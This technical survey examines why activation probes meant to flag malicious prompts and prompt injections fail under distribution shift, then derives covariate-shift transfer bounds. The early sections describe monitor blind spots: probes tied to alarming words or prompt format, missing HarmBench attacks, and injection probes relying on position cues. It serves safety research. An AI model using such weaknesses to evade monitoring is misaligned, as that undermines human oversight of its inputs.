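The best-known criticism of probes for malicious prompts uses prompts whose correct labels few people would dispute. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples were ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and the malicious ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Each dataset contributed at most 500 prompts. Each classifier took as input the last layer's activation vector at the final token of the prompt. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets was above 98% in every case.

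The team reports that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on three other datasets, though its own results include falls as small as 4.2 points. Accuracy was between 79% and 95% on Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, but only 0% to 31% on HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% on AdvBench.

Accuracy can be near zero because each of these test sets contains a single class. A classifier that flags nothing scores 0% on HarmBench and AdvBench, which are entirely malicious, and 100% on Dolly, which is entirely harmless. Chance performance is 50% for the average of the Dolly and HarmBench accuracies.

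| Model | Malicious training data | Dolly prompts wrongly flagged | HarmBench attacks caught | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% | 21.0% | 54.3% |
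| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2% | 2.5% | 48.7% |

Across all 14 combinations of model and training data, the average is between 44.9% and 57.5%. In nine of them, the classifier flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the attacks. So the test sets explain why accuracy could get close to zero, but the classifiers did fail, because they did about as well as random guessing at their default thresholds.

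Wang and colleagues ran several experiments to find out what the probes had learned. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100% on the original datasets. The vocabulary is therefore enough to separate the classes in those datasets, but the probes may not rely on it.

In a more informative experiment, the team had GPT-4o rewrite malicious prompts to be harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as malicious. GPT-4o then rephrased these versions without changing their meaning, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words innocently, as in a question about killing a Python process.

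The team edited the prompts directly, so these results are good evidence that phrasing affects a probe's output. The results don't include a harmful request rephrased in the same way, so they don't show whether probes also miss attacks in unfamiliar wording.

They also don't fully explain the failures on HarmBench and AdvBench, because a probe that flags any instruction with an alarming word should catch most of both. One possible explanation, which the team did not test, is that Alpaca consists mostly of commands and the two malicious training sets mostly of questions. A probe could then learn to flag questions and miss the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, which are mostly commands. This would be another format shortcut under true covariate shift.

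*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes why ordinary training tends to stop at such features. Once a model uses a shortcut to fit most of the examples confidently, the loss on those examples is close to zero, so training does little to make the model use other features. The model then overfits to the few examples where the shortcut fails. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, an ordinarily trained classifier was 90.6% accurate overall but 53.3% accurate on its worst subgroup.

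### Is the missing information in the activations?

A probe can miss harmful prompts because the activations don't contain the necessary information or because the probe's training didn't find it. Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation. When they asked three of their models whether prompts were safe, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the attacks in AdvBench and HarmBench, and nearly all the harmless prompts. But a model that is asked this question does further computation before it answers, so the activations from the prompt alone may not contain the answer.

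Other probes offer more direct evidence. The linear probe from Oldfield and colleagues caught 99% of HarmBench using Gemma-3-27B, the same model on which Wang and colleagues caught 0% to 16.5%. The two probes read different layers and combine tokens differently, but Wang and colleagues found that changing the layer made only a modest difference. The much larger and more varied training set is probably the main reason. (The probe that caught 99% also raised many false alarms on other datasets, so it doesn't detect harm cleanly either.)

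Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest itself, where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts. On types of prompt left out of training, they reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best classifier that saw only the text reached 0.73. The activations therefore contain useful information beyond the words. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier's was 0.64.

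Kale and Vishwanath isolated the effect of the training data. Injection probes are usually trained on conversations that contain an attack, where the examples just after the attack differ from the others in position and length as well as in content. A classifier given seven numbers about position and length instead of activations scored an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. They then added to the training data the same conversations without the attack, and harmless notices formatted like attacks. With the same probe classifier, false alarms fell from 59% to 17% on the attack-free conversations and from 95% to 11% on the notices (medians over six models). AUROC for distinguishing attacks from their attack-free versions rose from 0.92 to 0.98. The activations already contained the information needed, but the original training data did little to make the classifier use it.

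The gain was smaller in applications the probe had not seen. False alarms stayed low, but AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, and the share of plain-text attacks that the probe flagged fell from 89% to 58%.

In some cases, a probe may find the information only if the model is prompted for it. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, appended a short instruction to classify the input, then read the activations at the end of that instruction. They held out one dataset at a time and scored its attacks against a shared pool of harmless prompts, so that no test set had only one class. The instruction raised average AUROC by up to about 4 points, and on HarmBench with Llama-3.1-8B from 81 to 91. Asking the model to sort inputs into meaningless classes A and B worked about as well as naming "malicious" and "benign", while an irrelevant sentence had no effect on Llama. David and Fomin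 do not claim that the improved probes detect harm itself.

### What unlabelled inputs can reveal

A developer who sees only unlabelled deployment inputs can detect a change in p(x) but not a change in p(y|x) alone. The reason, given in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), is that any statistic a monitor computes from the inputs is a function of x, so if the distribution of x stays the same, the distribution of the statistic does too. Such statistics include a classifier's scores, its confidence and its disagreement with other classifiers. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that when only the labelling rule changes, no summary of a stock-ranking model's predicted errors detects the change better than chance.

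If a company rewrites its policy or changes its annotators while traffic stays the same, monitoring the inputs will not reveal the change. If the traffic changes too, *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) counts the combined change as detectable. But the alarm comes from the inputs and would be the same if the labelling rule had not changed.

Whether a monitor can detect a change in a feature that the classifier ignores depends on what the monitor reads. In the two-feature example, b is evenly split in both S and T, so a monitor that reads only b detects no change. A monitor that reads both features can detect the change because they disagree on 50% of prompts in T, compared with 1% in S. Monitoring the text or the full activations is therefore safer than monitoring only the probe's score.

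Reviewers can detect a policy mismatch before deployment by relabelling a small random sample of source examples under the deployer's policy. If none of 300 labels changes, the share that would change across S is below 1% with 95% confidence, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. This check is weak for kinds of input that are rare in S and common in T, so those need labelled examples of their own.

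## What can be guaranteed from the overlap between training and deployment inputs?

If covariate shift holds exactly and S covers every kind of input found in T, source data determine the target risk of any classifier. The density ratio, r(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x), links S to T, and the guarantees weaken as r(x) grows.

### From source risk to target risk

Let L(x) be a classifier's average loss on input x, which is the same in both domains. Multiplying and dividing by p_S(x) gives the reweighting identity:

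R_T(h) = Σ_x p_T(x) L(x) = Σ_x p_S(x) r(x) L(x) = E_S[r(x) ℓ(h(x), y)].

Target risk equals the loss weighted by r(x) and averaged over the source distribution. This identity requires p_S(x) > 0 wherever p_T(x) > 0.

In the two-feature example, r is 0.25/0.495 ≈ 0.505 for prompts whose content and format agree, and 0.25/0.005 = 50 for the rest. The largest value, B, is therefore 50. The format reader, whose source error is 5.9%, is wrong on 5% of the agreeing prompts and 95% of the disagreeing ones. Reweighting these errors gives its target error:

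0.99 × 0.505 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 50 × 0.95 = 0.50.

Since r(x) never exceeds B, the identity implies that R_T(h) ≤ B · R_S(h). This bound is vacuous here, because 50 × 5.9% is 295%. Even for the content reader, the best possible classifier, the bound is 250%. Its 5% error comes from labels that no classifier could predict, and the bound multiplies that error by 50 even though such labels are no more common in T.

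Excess risk avoids this problem. Let L*(x) be the lowest loss that any prediction could achieve on x. The difference L(x) − L*(x) is never negative, and under covariate shift it is the same in both domains. Applying the identity to this difference gives

target excess = E_S[r(x) (L(x) − L*(x))] ≤ B × source excess.

For the format reader, the bound is 50 × 0.9 = 45 percentage points, which equals its true target excess because all of its avoidable mistakes fall on prompts where r = 50. A classifier with the same source excess from mistakes on agreeing prompts would have a target excess of only about 0.45 points.

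This bound requires a very accurate source test. To guarantee a target error of at most 10% in the example, the source excess must be at most 0.1 points, and by Hoeffding's inequality it takes about 1.8 million labelled examples to measure an error rate that precisely. The test also measures total error, so a developer who sees 5.9% can't tell that 5 points of it are unavoidable and only the rest is excess. The developer can work out the excess only if the labels are so clear-cut that the unavoidable error is known to be near zero. And if a linear probe can't represent the best rule, some source excess remains however much data it trains on, and B multiplies that too.

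### Importance weighting and effective sample size

Importance weighting applies the identity by weighting each labelled source example by r(x) and averaging the losses. A developer can use this average to estimate target risk, or train a classifier by minimising it. Shimodaira's 2000 paper showed that weighting matters in training when the model can't represent the true rule. Such a model can't fit the rule everywhere, and the weights make it fit best where T has most of its inputs. If the model can represent the rule, unweighted training also finds it, given enough data.

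The weighted average is correct in expectation but can be very noisy. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, relate the noise to the second moment of the weights, E_S[r²]. The weights average 1 under S, so their variance is E_S[r²] − 1. A common rule of thumb is that n weighted examples are worth about

n_eff = n / E_S[r²]

examples from T, the effective sample size. In the two-feature example, E_S[r²] = 0.99 × 0.505² + 0.01 × 50² ≈ 25.3, so 10,000 source prompts are worth about 400 target prompts. Only about 100 of the 10,000 have content and format that disagree, and those 100 stand in for half of T.

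A bound that uses only B can be much looser than one that also uses the second moment. With 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only B, gives the weighted estimate a margin of 68 percentage points, too wide to be useful. Under a bound from Cortes and colleagues that uses both quantities, the true risk exceeds the estimate by at most 13 points.

The second moment can be finite even when r(x) has no maximum. For two one-dimensional Gaussian distributions, this happens whenever the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues prove that importance weighting still works then, although their simplest bound shrinks as n^(−3/8) instead of the usual n^(−1/2). In a two-dimensional simulation, training with importance weights succeeded when the source was 0.75 times as wide as the target, but when it was 0.3 times as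 wide, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points. When the source is much narrower than the target, a handful of extreme points get nearly all the weight and determine which classifier training selects.

A better estimator can't fully solve this problem. Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, studies how well any method can estimate the average label in T from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. If the second moment is finite and the labelling function is smooth enough, the squared error can fall in proportion to 1/n. Viel proves that under weaker conditions on the overlap, the worst-case error falls more slowly for every estimator, however smooth the function is.

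These results assume that r(x) is known. In practice a developer has to estimate it, which adds further error and often fails in high dimensions.

### Overlap in thousands of dimensions

Small differences between S and T add up across the coordinates of an activation vector. Suppose S is a Gaussian with mean zero and the identity matrix as its covariance, and T is the same Gaussian moved by a vector μ of length δ. Then r(x) = exp(μ · x − δ²/2), and

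E_S[r²] = exp(−δ²) · E_S[exp(2μ · x)] = exp(−δ²) · exp(2δ²) = exp(δ²).

The second moment is 2.7 at δ = 1 but about 8,100 at δ = 3. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations in each of 4,096 coordinates gives δ² = 4,096 × 0.05² = 10.24 and a second moment of about 28,000. A million labelled source examples are then worth about 36 examples from T. The best guess about whether an input came from S or T is right 51% of the time using any one coordinate and 94.5% of the time using all of them.

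*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines what strict overlap implies when inputs have many dimensions. The paper is about causal inference, where the two groups are treated and untreated people, but the same mathematics applies to S and T. Strict overlap means that r(x) always lies between two positive constants, say 1/B and B. In a pool with equal numbers from S and T, no classifier can then identify an input's domain with accuracy above B/(1 + B), which is 98% for B = 50. This limit doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, so each extra coordinate must on average add less and less information about the domain.

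Strict overlap also limits the difference between the means. If the covariance of S is the identity matrix, B = 50 and there are 4,096 coordinates, the means can differ by at most 0.11 standard deviations per coordinate on average. The means can differ more if a few directions hold most of the variance. Two distributions can meet this limit without strict overlap. The Gaussian shift of 0.05 meets it, but its density ratio is unbounded, as it is for any two different Gaussians with the same covariance.

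Adding features therefore makes overlap less plausible, but leaving features out can change the labelling rule, as happened when the content was hidden. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same tension for medical and social data.

High-dimensional inputs are not a problem if the shift acts through only a few features. D'Amour and colleagues show that if some summary of x contains all the information about which domain x came from, overlap in the summary is enough. In the two-feature example, r depends only on whether content and format agree. Adding thousands of features whose distribution given a and b is the same in S and T would leave B at 50.

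Real prompt datasets seem to overlap very little. No set of inputs can be more than B times as common in T as in S, so a classifier that recognises the domain gives a lower limit on B. Fomin's classifier correctly identified which of 18 datasets a prompt came from for 96.6% of prompts. If the datasets were equally represented, it would wrongly assign about 0.2% of the other datasets' prompts to any given dataset. For a typical held-out dataset, B would then be at least about 0.966/0.002, or 480, and a source excess of 0.1 points could become 48 points. Yet Fomin's Llama probe still had an AUROC of 0.912 on held-out data. The bound also covers a classifier whose mistakes are concentrated on the inputs that are rarest in S relative to T, and a trained probe need not be that bad.

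### The distance between the domains

Another kind of bound adds a penalty to the source error instead of multiplying that error by a factor. The best-known version, in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues, 2010), considers only the classifiers in a chosen class H, such as all linear probes on a given layer. The distance d_H(S, T) is the largest difference between S and T in how often any two classifiers in H disagree.

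Let h* be the classifier in H with the lowest sum of source and target errors, and call that sum λ*. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The rate of disagreement in T is at most the rate in S plus d_H. And if they disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong. Putting these steps together gives

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d_H(S, T) + λ*.

This bound is useful because its distance can be estimated from unlabelled inputs and depends only on differences relevant to H. In the two-feature example, the content reader and the format reader disagree on 1% of S and 50% of T, so the distance is 0.49. The content reader has the lowest joint error, 5% + 5% = 10%.

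| Upper bound on target error | Content reader | Format reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B × source error | 250% | 295% |
| Source error + distance + joint error | 64% | 65% |
| Unavoidable error + B × source excess | 5% | 50% |
| True target error | 5% | 50% |

The distance bound is vacuous for both classifiers and barely distinguishes them, because it adds the same 59 points to each. More source data wouldn't help, since the distance and λ* don't depend on the sample size.

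*Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions* (Feng and Tian, 2024) gives an even simpler case where the distance is misleading. The source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the target inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label changes at 1/2. For threshold classifiers, the distance is 0.5. But r is never more than 2, so target excess is at most twice source excess and goes to zero as source excess does.

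The joint error λ* is a bigger problem, because it involves target labels and so can't be estimated from unlabelled deployment data. Leaving it out means assuming that some classifier in H works well in both domains. Covariate shift doesn't guarantee this, because even when the same labelling rule applies in both domains, the best linear approximation to it can differ greatly between S and T.

### How much target excess a given source excess allows

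Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning*, start from the question that these bounds try to answer. Among the classifiers in H whose source excess is at most ε, what is the largest target excess? They call the answer, as a function of ε, the weak modulus of transfer:

M(ε) = max { target excess of h : h in H, source excess of h ≤ ε }.

Formally, M(ε) is a supremum, and excess error is measured against the best classifier in H. The B bound gives M(ε) ≤ Bε when H contains the best possible classifier. The distance bound and several other similarity measures, including one for linear predictors, also give upper limits on M.

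The true curve can be lower than any of these. In the two-feature example, a classifier that gives one fixed answer for each combination of a and b gets each row of the earlier table entirely right or entirely wrong. The error that adds the least source excess is on one of the two kinds of disagreeing prompt, and it adds 0.45 points of source excess and 22.5 points of target excess. So M(ε) is zero for ε below 0.45 points, rises to 22.5 points at 0.45, and rises to 45 points at 0.9, the format reader's source excess.

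If M(ε) stays large as ε approaches zero, even unlimited source data can't guarantee a good target classifier. This happens when content and format always agree in S, because the two readers are then equally good there. A few target labels could rule out the format reader, but M(ε) doesn't reflect that. Hanneke and Kpotufe therefore define a strong modulus, which covers only classifiers that also do reasonably well on T.

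M is hard to estimate, because it depends on the lowest achievable risks in both domains. The two authors show that a learner with labels from both domains can benefit from it anyway. The learner picks any classifier that neither the source data nor the target data rule out. If there is none, it uses the classifier that does best on the target data. With high probability, the target excess is no larger than the target data alone would guarantee, and no larger than M allows.

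Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, prove a short lemma that also covers changes in the labelling rule. They study language models that classify a query with the help of labelled examples retrieved from a database, where the database is S and the queries are T. For each input, they compare how far p(y = +1 | x) is from one half in S and in T. Suppose that S and T favour the same label, and that the source's lean is at least s times the target's, on all but a share q of target inputs. Then

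target excess ≤ q + (B/s) × source excess.

With q = 0 and s = 1, this reduces to the B bound. If target raters split 95 to 5 on every input and source raters 60 to 40, then s = 0.10/0.45 ≈ 0.22 and the multiplier is 4.5 times as large. The lemma follows from comparing how much a mistake on each input adds to the source and target excess. On the share q of inputs where source labels may be misleading, the excess is at most 1 per input. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method trained only on source data can guarantee a target excess below q/2.

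### Training on a mixture of source and target data

A developer with some labelled target examples can add them to the training data. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, derive exactly what a small excess on such a mixture guarantees on the target. Let α be the total weight of the target data and 1 − α the weight of the source data. At each input x, a domain's "vote" is its density multiplied by p(y = +1 | x) − p(y = −1 | x), and the mixture's vote is the weighted sum of the two.

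If the source and target favour different labels at an input, the mixture can favour the source's label. With a target vote of +0.2 and a source vote of −0.3, this happens once the source weight is above 0.4. A classifier that fits the mixture perfectly is then wrong on the target at that input. The total target excess from all such inputs is the conversion curve's value at zero mixture excess, so that much target excess remains possible even when the classifier fits the mixture perfectly.

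Elsewhere, a mistake adds to both the target excess and the mixture excess, and the ratio between them varies from input to input. The worst classifier with a given mixture excess makes its mistakes where this ratio is highest, then where it is next highest, and so on. Adding up the resulting target excess gives the whole curve. Chen and Feng prove that some classifier reaches the curve at every point, so no better guarantee can come from the mixture excess alone. (Their theorem uses the hinge loss, the loss of support vector machines, with scores limited to the range −1 to 1. For classifiers that output only −1 or 1, this excess is twice the excess error on both distributions, so the ratios are the same.)

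Under covariate shift, the domains never favour opposite labels, so the curve starts at zero. The ratio at input x simplifies to

1 / (α + (1 − α)/r(x)),

which is never more than 1/α. In the two-feature example, giving target data 10% of the weight reduces the largest ratio from 50 to 8.5. The limit of 1/α holds even for inputs that never occur in S, because the target data cover them.

The drawback is a noisier training set if there are few target examples. Chen and Feng measure the set's effective size by the reciprocal of the largest weight on any one example. If 100 target examples share 10% of the weight and 10,000 source examples share the rest, each target example has weight 0.001, so the effective size is 1,000. Lowering α would increase the effective size but also the largest ratio.

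### When the source does not cover the target

If some target inputs never occur in S, B is infinite and the reweighting identity fails. Two labelling rules can give opposite labels to these uncovered inputs, which make up a share q of T, and agree on every other input. The source data are the same under both rules, so a learner can't tell which is correct. Its answer on each uncovered input is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so its target error is at least q/2 under at least one of them. Unlabelled target inputs don't help because they are also the same under both rules.

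This problem can arise even when the domains look almost identical. Feng and Tian present an example from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010), which examines what assumptions a learner needs. In the example, 1,000 points are spaced evenly along a line, with the odd-numbered points as source inputs and the even-numbered points as target inputs. For classifiers that put a threshold on the line, the distance between the domains is only about 0.002. Every source point is harmless, and the target points are either all harmless or all harmful. In both cases a single rule labels the whole line, so covariate shift holds, and each domain has a threshold that classifies it perfectly. But the source labels and the unlabelled target points are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell which case is true or detect that the joint error λ* is close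 to 100% in the harmful case.

A learner may still need a lot of data under assumptions that rule out such cases. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that the total sample needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related. In some settings, however, most of that sample can be unlabelled target inputs, which are usually much cheaper than labelled ones.

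### Structure in place of overlap

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, argue that the impossibility results are too pessimistic because they allow uncovered inputs to have any labels, while many models do well on inputs quite unlike their training data. They assume that a known collection of feature maps contains at least one good map. A good map keeps the information needed to classify S, places every target input close to some source input, and places inputs from the two domains close together only if they have the same correct label.

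Given a good map, a learner can classify each target input by a vote among its nearest source examples in the mapped space. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, with enough source data, the learner's target error approaches the lowest possible, even if S and T have no inputs in common.

Usually the learner has to find the good map, and the data it needs depend on how the bad maps fail. If every bad map loses accuracy on S, labelled source data are enough. If a bad map keeps that accuracy but leaves some target inputs far from any source input, unlabelled target inputs can reveal the problem. If a bad map has neither flaw, only target labels can rule it out. The number of labels needed depends on how rich the collection of maps is. For maps that each select K of D coordinates, it grows roughly in proportion to K log D, so a large D is not in itself a serious obstacle.

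Choosing a map in the two-feature example requires target labels if content and format always agree in S. One candidate map keeps only the content and the other keeps only the format. Both classify S equally well, and both give every target prompt the same representation as some source prompts, so unlabelled data can't be used to choose between them. When a target prompt's content and format disagree, its label matches the content 95% of the time and the format 5% of the time. One such label will usually favour the right map by 19 to 1, and two that favour the same map give odds of 361 to 1. These odds assume that one of the two maps is right for T, which source data can't confirm.

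## What does a transfer-risk bound for a linear predictor guarantee?

The bound based on B holds for every classifier, regardless of which inputs it gets wrong, but a linear probe can make only certain patterns of mistakes. Its score is a weighted sum of features, so an error in one weight shifts each input's score in proportion to the value of that feature, and the resulting loss depends on how much the data vary in that direction. For squared loss, this leads to a bound that replaces B with the covariance ratio κ, which is often much smaller.

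### One set of weights for both domains

Let y be +1 for harmful inputs and −1 for harmless ones. Append a 1 to every activation vector, so that the probe's constant becomes one more weight. The squared risk on domain D is

R_D(w) = E_D[(y − w·x)²].

Now assume that the average label at each input is a linear function of x, with the same weights w* in both domains: E[y|x] = w*·x. Write v = w − w* for the error in the probe's weights. Then y − w·x = (y − w*·x) − v·x, and expanding the square gives

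R_D(w) = E_D[(y − w*·x)²] − 2E_D[(y − w*·x)(v·x)] + E_D[(v·x)²].

The first term is noise that no choice of weights can remove. The middle term is zero, because y − w*·x averages to zero at every x. The last term is therefore the excess risk:

excess_D(w) = E_D[(v·x)²] = vᵀΣ_D v.

The same v appears in both domains, and only the second-moment matrix changes. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression from a slightly weaker assumption, that a single w* minimises the risk in both domains.

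To compare the two excesses, substitute u = Σ_S^(1/2) v, which requires S to vary at least a little in every direction. The source excess becomes uᵀu and the target excess becomes uᵀ(Σ_S^(-1/2) Σ_T Σ_S^(-1/2))u. The second is at most the matrix's top eigenvalue times the first, and that eigenvalue is κ. So

target excess ≤ κ × source excess.

When u points along the top eigenvector, the two sides are equal. No smaller multiplier would work for every w.

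### Why κ is never larger than B

For any direction v, the reweighting identity gives

E_T[(v·x)²] = E_S[r(x)(v·x)²] ≤ B · E_S[(v·x)²].

The target's variation is therefore at most B times the source's in every direction, and κ is the largest of these ratios, so κ ≤ B. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses this inequality as a step in a proof. In offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to make decisions from logged data, researchers call κ the relative condition number. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) uses it instead of the density ratio for several models with linear structure, and *Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration* (2023) describes bounding it as a considerably weaker condition than bounding the density ratio.

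The difference can be enormous. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the target is the source moved by a vector μ of length δ, B is infinite. But Σ_S is the identity and Σ_T is the identity plus μμᵀ, so

κ = 1 + δ².

For δ = 3, κ is 10, or 10.9 if the probe also has an adjustable constant. With a shift of 0.05 standard deviations in each of 4,096 coordinates, κ is only 11.2.

Both matrices must use the same origin. An analyst who first subtracted each domain's own mean would get κ = 1 here and miss the shift.

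### The content reader and the format reader

In the two-feature example, content a and format b agree on 99% of prompts in S and 50% in T. The average of a·b is therefore 0.98 in S and 0 in T:

Σ_S = [[1, 0.98], [0.98, 1]], Σ_T = [[1, 0], [0, 1]].

Σ_S has eigenvalue 1.98 in the direction (1, 1), where the features rise and fall together, and 0.02 in the direction (1, −1), where one rises as the other falls. Since Σ_T is the identity, κ = 1/0.02 = 50, the same as B.

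The label agrees with *a* in 95% of cases, so the average label is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 when *a* = +1 and −0.9 when *a* = −1. This gives w* = (0.9, 0). A format reader with weights (0, 0.9) has v = (−0.9, 0.9), which lies exactly in the direction where S hardly varies. The squared length of v is 1.62, so the format reader's excess is 0.02 × 1.62 = 0.0324 in S and 1.62 in T. The ratio is 50, and the bound holds with equality.

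Other mistakes are harmless. A probe with weights (1.0, 0.1) has v = (0.1, 0.1), in the direction where S varies most. Its source excess is 0.0396, slightly worse than the format reader's, but its target excess is only 0.02, and it classifies every prompt by content. The κ bound allows a target excess of 1.98, about a hundred times the actual value, because it depends on the size of the source excess but doesn't depend on the direction of v.

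### From squared loss to classification errors

A deployer cares about wrong decisions, and squared loss is only a stand-in for them. Suppose the probe flags an input when w·x is positive. The best possible classifier uses the sign of w*·x. If the two signs differ at x, the probe's error rate there is higher by |w*·x|, the difference between the probabilities of the two labels. But if the signs differ, w·x and w*·x lie on opposite sides of zero, so |w*·x| is at most |v·x|. Averaging over T, and using the fact that the average of a quantity never exceeds the square root of its average square,

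target excess error ≤ E_T|v·x| ≤ √(target squared excess) ≤ √(κ × source squared excess).

Taking the square root makes the bound loose. In T, the format reader's squared excess of 1.62 gives a limit of 127 percentage points on its excess error, which is actually 45 points. In S, the limit is 18 points and the actual excess error is 0.9. The limit in S is 20 times the actual value because all the mistakes fall on 1% of prompts, and squaring exaggerates errors that are rare but large.

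A margin assumption removes the square root. Suppose |w*·x| is at least m on all but a share q of target inputs, so few inputs are close calls. Where the signs differ and |w*·x| ≥ m, the increase in error is

|w*·x| ≤ (v·x)² / |w*·x| ≤ (v·x)² / m.

On the remaining inputs the increase is less than m. Therefore

target excess error ≤ κ × source squared excess / m + qm.

In the example, |w*·x| is 0.9 for every prompt, so m = 0.9 and q = 0.

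| Excess error of the format reader | In S | In T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True value | 0.9 points | 45 points |
| Square-root bound | 18 points | 127 points |
| Margin bound | 3.6 points | 180 points |

The margin bound is tighter than the square-root bound when the source squared excess is small and looser when it is large. The square-root bound guarantees a target excess error of at most 5 points only if the source squared excess is at most 0.00005. The margin bound guarantees the same for a source squared excess of up to 0.0009, which is 18 times as large.

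For the format reader, both are worse than the simpler bound of B times source excess error, which gave exactly 45 points. Because κ equals B in this example, using κ doesn't tighten the linear bound, and the conversion then loosens it. The linear bound is worth using when κ is far below B, as with the Gaussian shift.

### Learning the weights from a finite sample

A source test can't separate the excess risk from the noise, which contributes 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 to the squared risk in the example. But for a probe trained by least squares, theory predicts the excess risk from the sample size.

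Suppose there are n source examples with labels y = w*·x + noise, and the noise has variance σ². Least squares gets the right weights on average. Its error v has a covariance matrix of about (σ²/n) Σ_S^(-1), because the weights are hardest to learn in directions where the inputs hardly vary. The target excess is vᵀΣ_T v, and its average is

expected target excess ≈ σ² · trace(Σ_T Σ_S^(-1)) / n.

The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, and κ is the largest of them. Without shift, the trace equals d, the number of weights. With shift, it is at most κd, and much less if the target's extra variation lies in a few directions. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) uses the cruder form of the bound, in which κ multiplies a source error of order d/n.

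The trace in the two-feature example is 1/1.98 + 1/0.02 = 50.5. With 10,000 source prompts, the expected target excess is 0.19 × 50.5/10,000, or about 0.001. This corresponds to at most 0.11 percentage points of excess error under the margin conversion, or 3.1 under the square-root conversion. So least squares with 10,000 prompts should produce a content reader, even though the κ bound for the format reader was very high. The results differ because the κ bound has to hold for every weight vector a developer might end up with, while the trace formula describes the one that least squares usually finds.

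The formula relies on the sample resembling S. If content and format happen to agree on every prompt in a small sample, the sample's second-moment matrix has an eigenvalue of zero, and least squares can't determine the weights.

In high dimensions, the shift can add surprisingly little to the expected excess risk. For the Gaussian shift of 0.05 in each of 4,096 coordinates, the trace is d + δ² = 4,106, so the shift raises the expected excess risk by 0.25%. For Gaussian inputs, the exact formula replaces n with n − d − 1. With 100,000 examples, it gives an increase from 4.27% to 4.28% of the noise variance. Importance weighting would do far more harm than the shift, because with very large samples, weighting each example by r(x) multiplies the expected excess risk by about 28,000.

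Could a cleverer method beat least squares? Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, answer this for cases where the source and target matrices have the same eigenvectors. Let s_i and t_i be the source and target variation along each one. If w* can be arbitrarily long, the smallest worst-case excess that any estimator linear in the labels can achieve is

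(σ²/n) · Σ_i t_i/s_i,

which is the trace formula again. They also prove that no estimator of any kind can get the worst case below 80% of what the best linear one achieves. An earlier lower bound, from Kalan and colleagues, used d times the smallest ratio t_i/s_i instead of the sum. In the two-feature example the ratios are 0.505 and 50, so the older bound has 1.01 where the new one has 50.5, and it would have missed the difficulty altogether.

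Liu and colleagues extend the lower bound to any pair of second-moment matrices, including pairs with different eigenvectors. They also show that an optimal estimator is a linear transformation of the best source estimator. Computing the transformation requires both matrices, but unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate them.

### Logistic regression

So far the average label has been linear in x, which is a problem for a classifier. An average of labels that are +1 or −1 can't exceed 1, but w*·x has no upper limit if x is Gaussian. The Gaussian results still make sense for a numerical label, such as a severity score. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, avoids this problem by passing w*·x through a function that always returns a probability.

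Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a version of the trace result for a wide range of models, including logistic regression. Maximum likelihood means choosing the weights under which the observed labels are most probable, and for logistic regression this is the same as minimising the average logistic loss. If the model contains the true rule and n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − 2ε,

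target excess loss ≤ C · trace(I_T I_S^(-1)) · log(d/ε) / n,

where C is a fixed constant. The density ratio need not be bounded.

I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how sharply the expected loss curves around w*. For logistic regression, with p(x) the true probability that x is harmful,

I_D = E_D[p(x)(1 − p(x)) xxᵀ].

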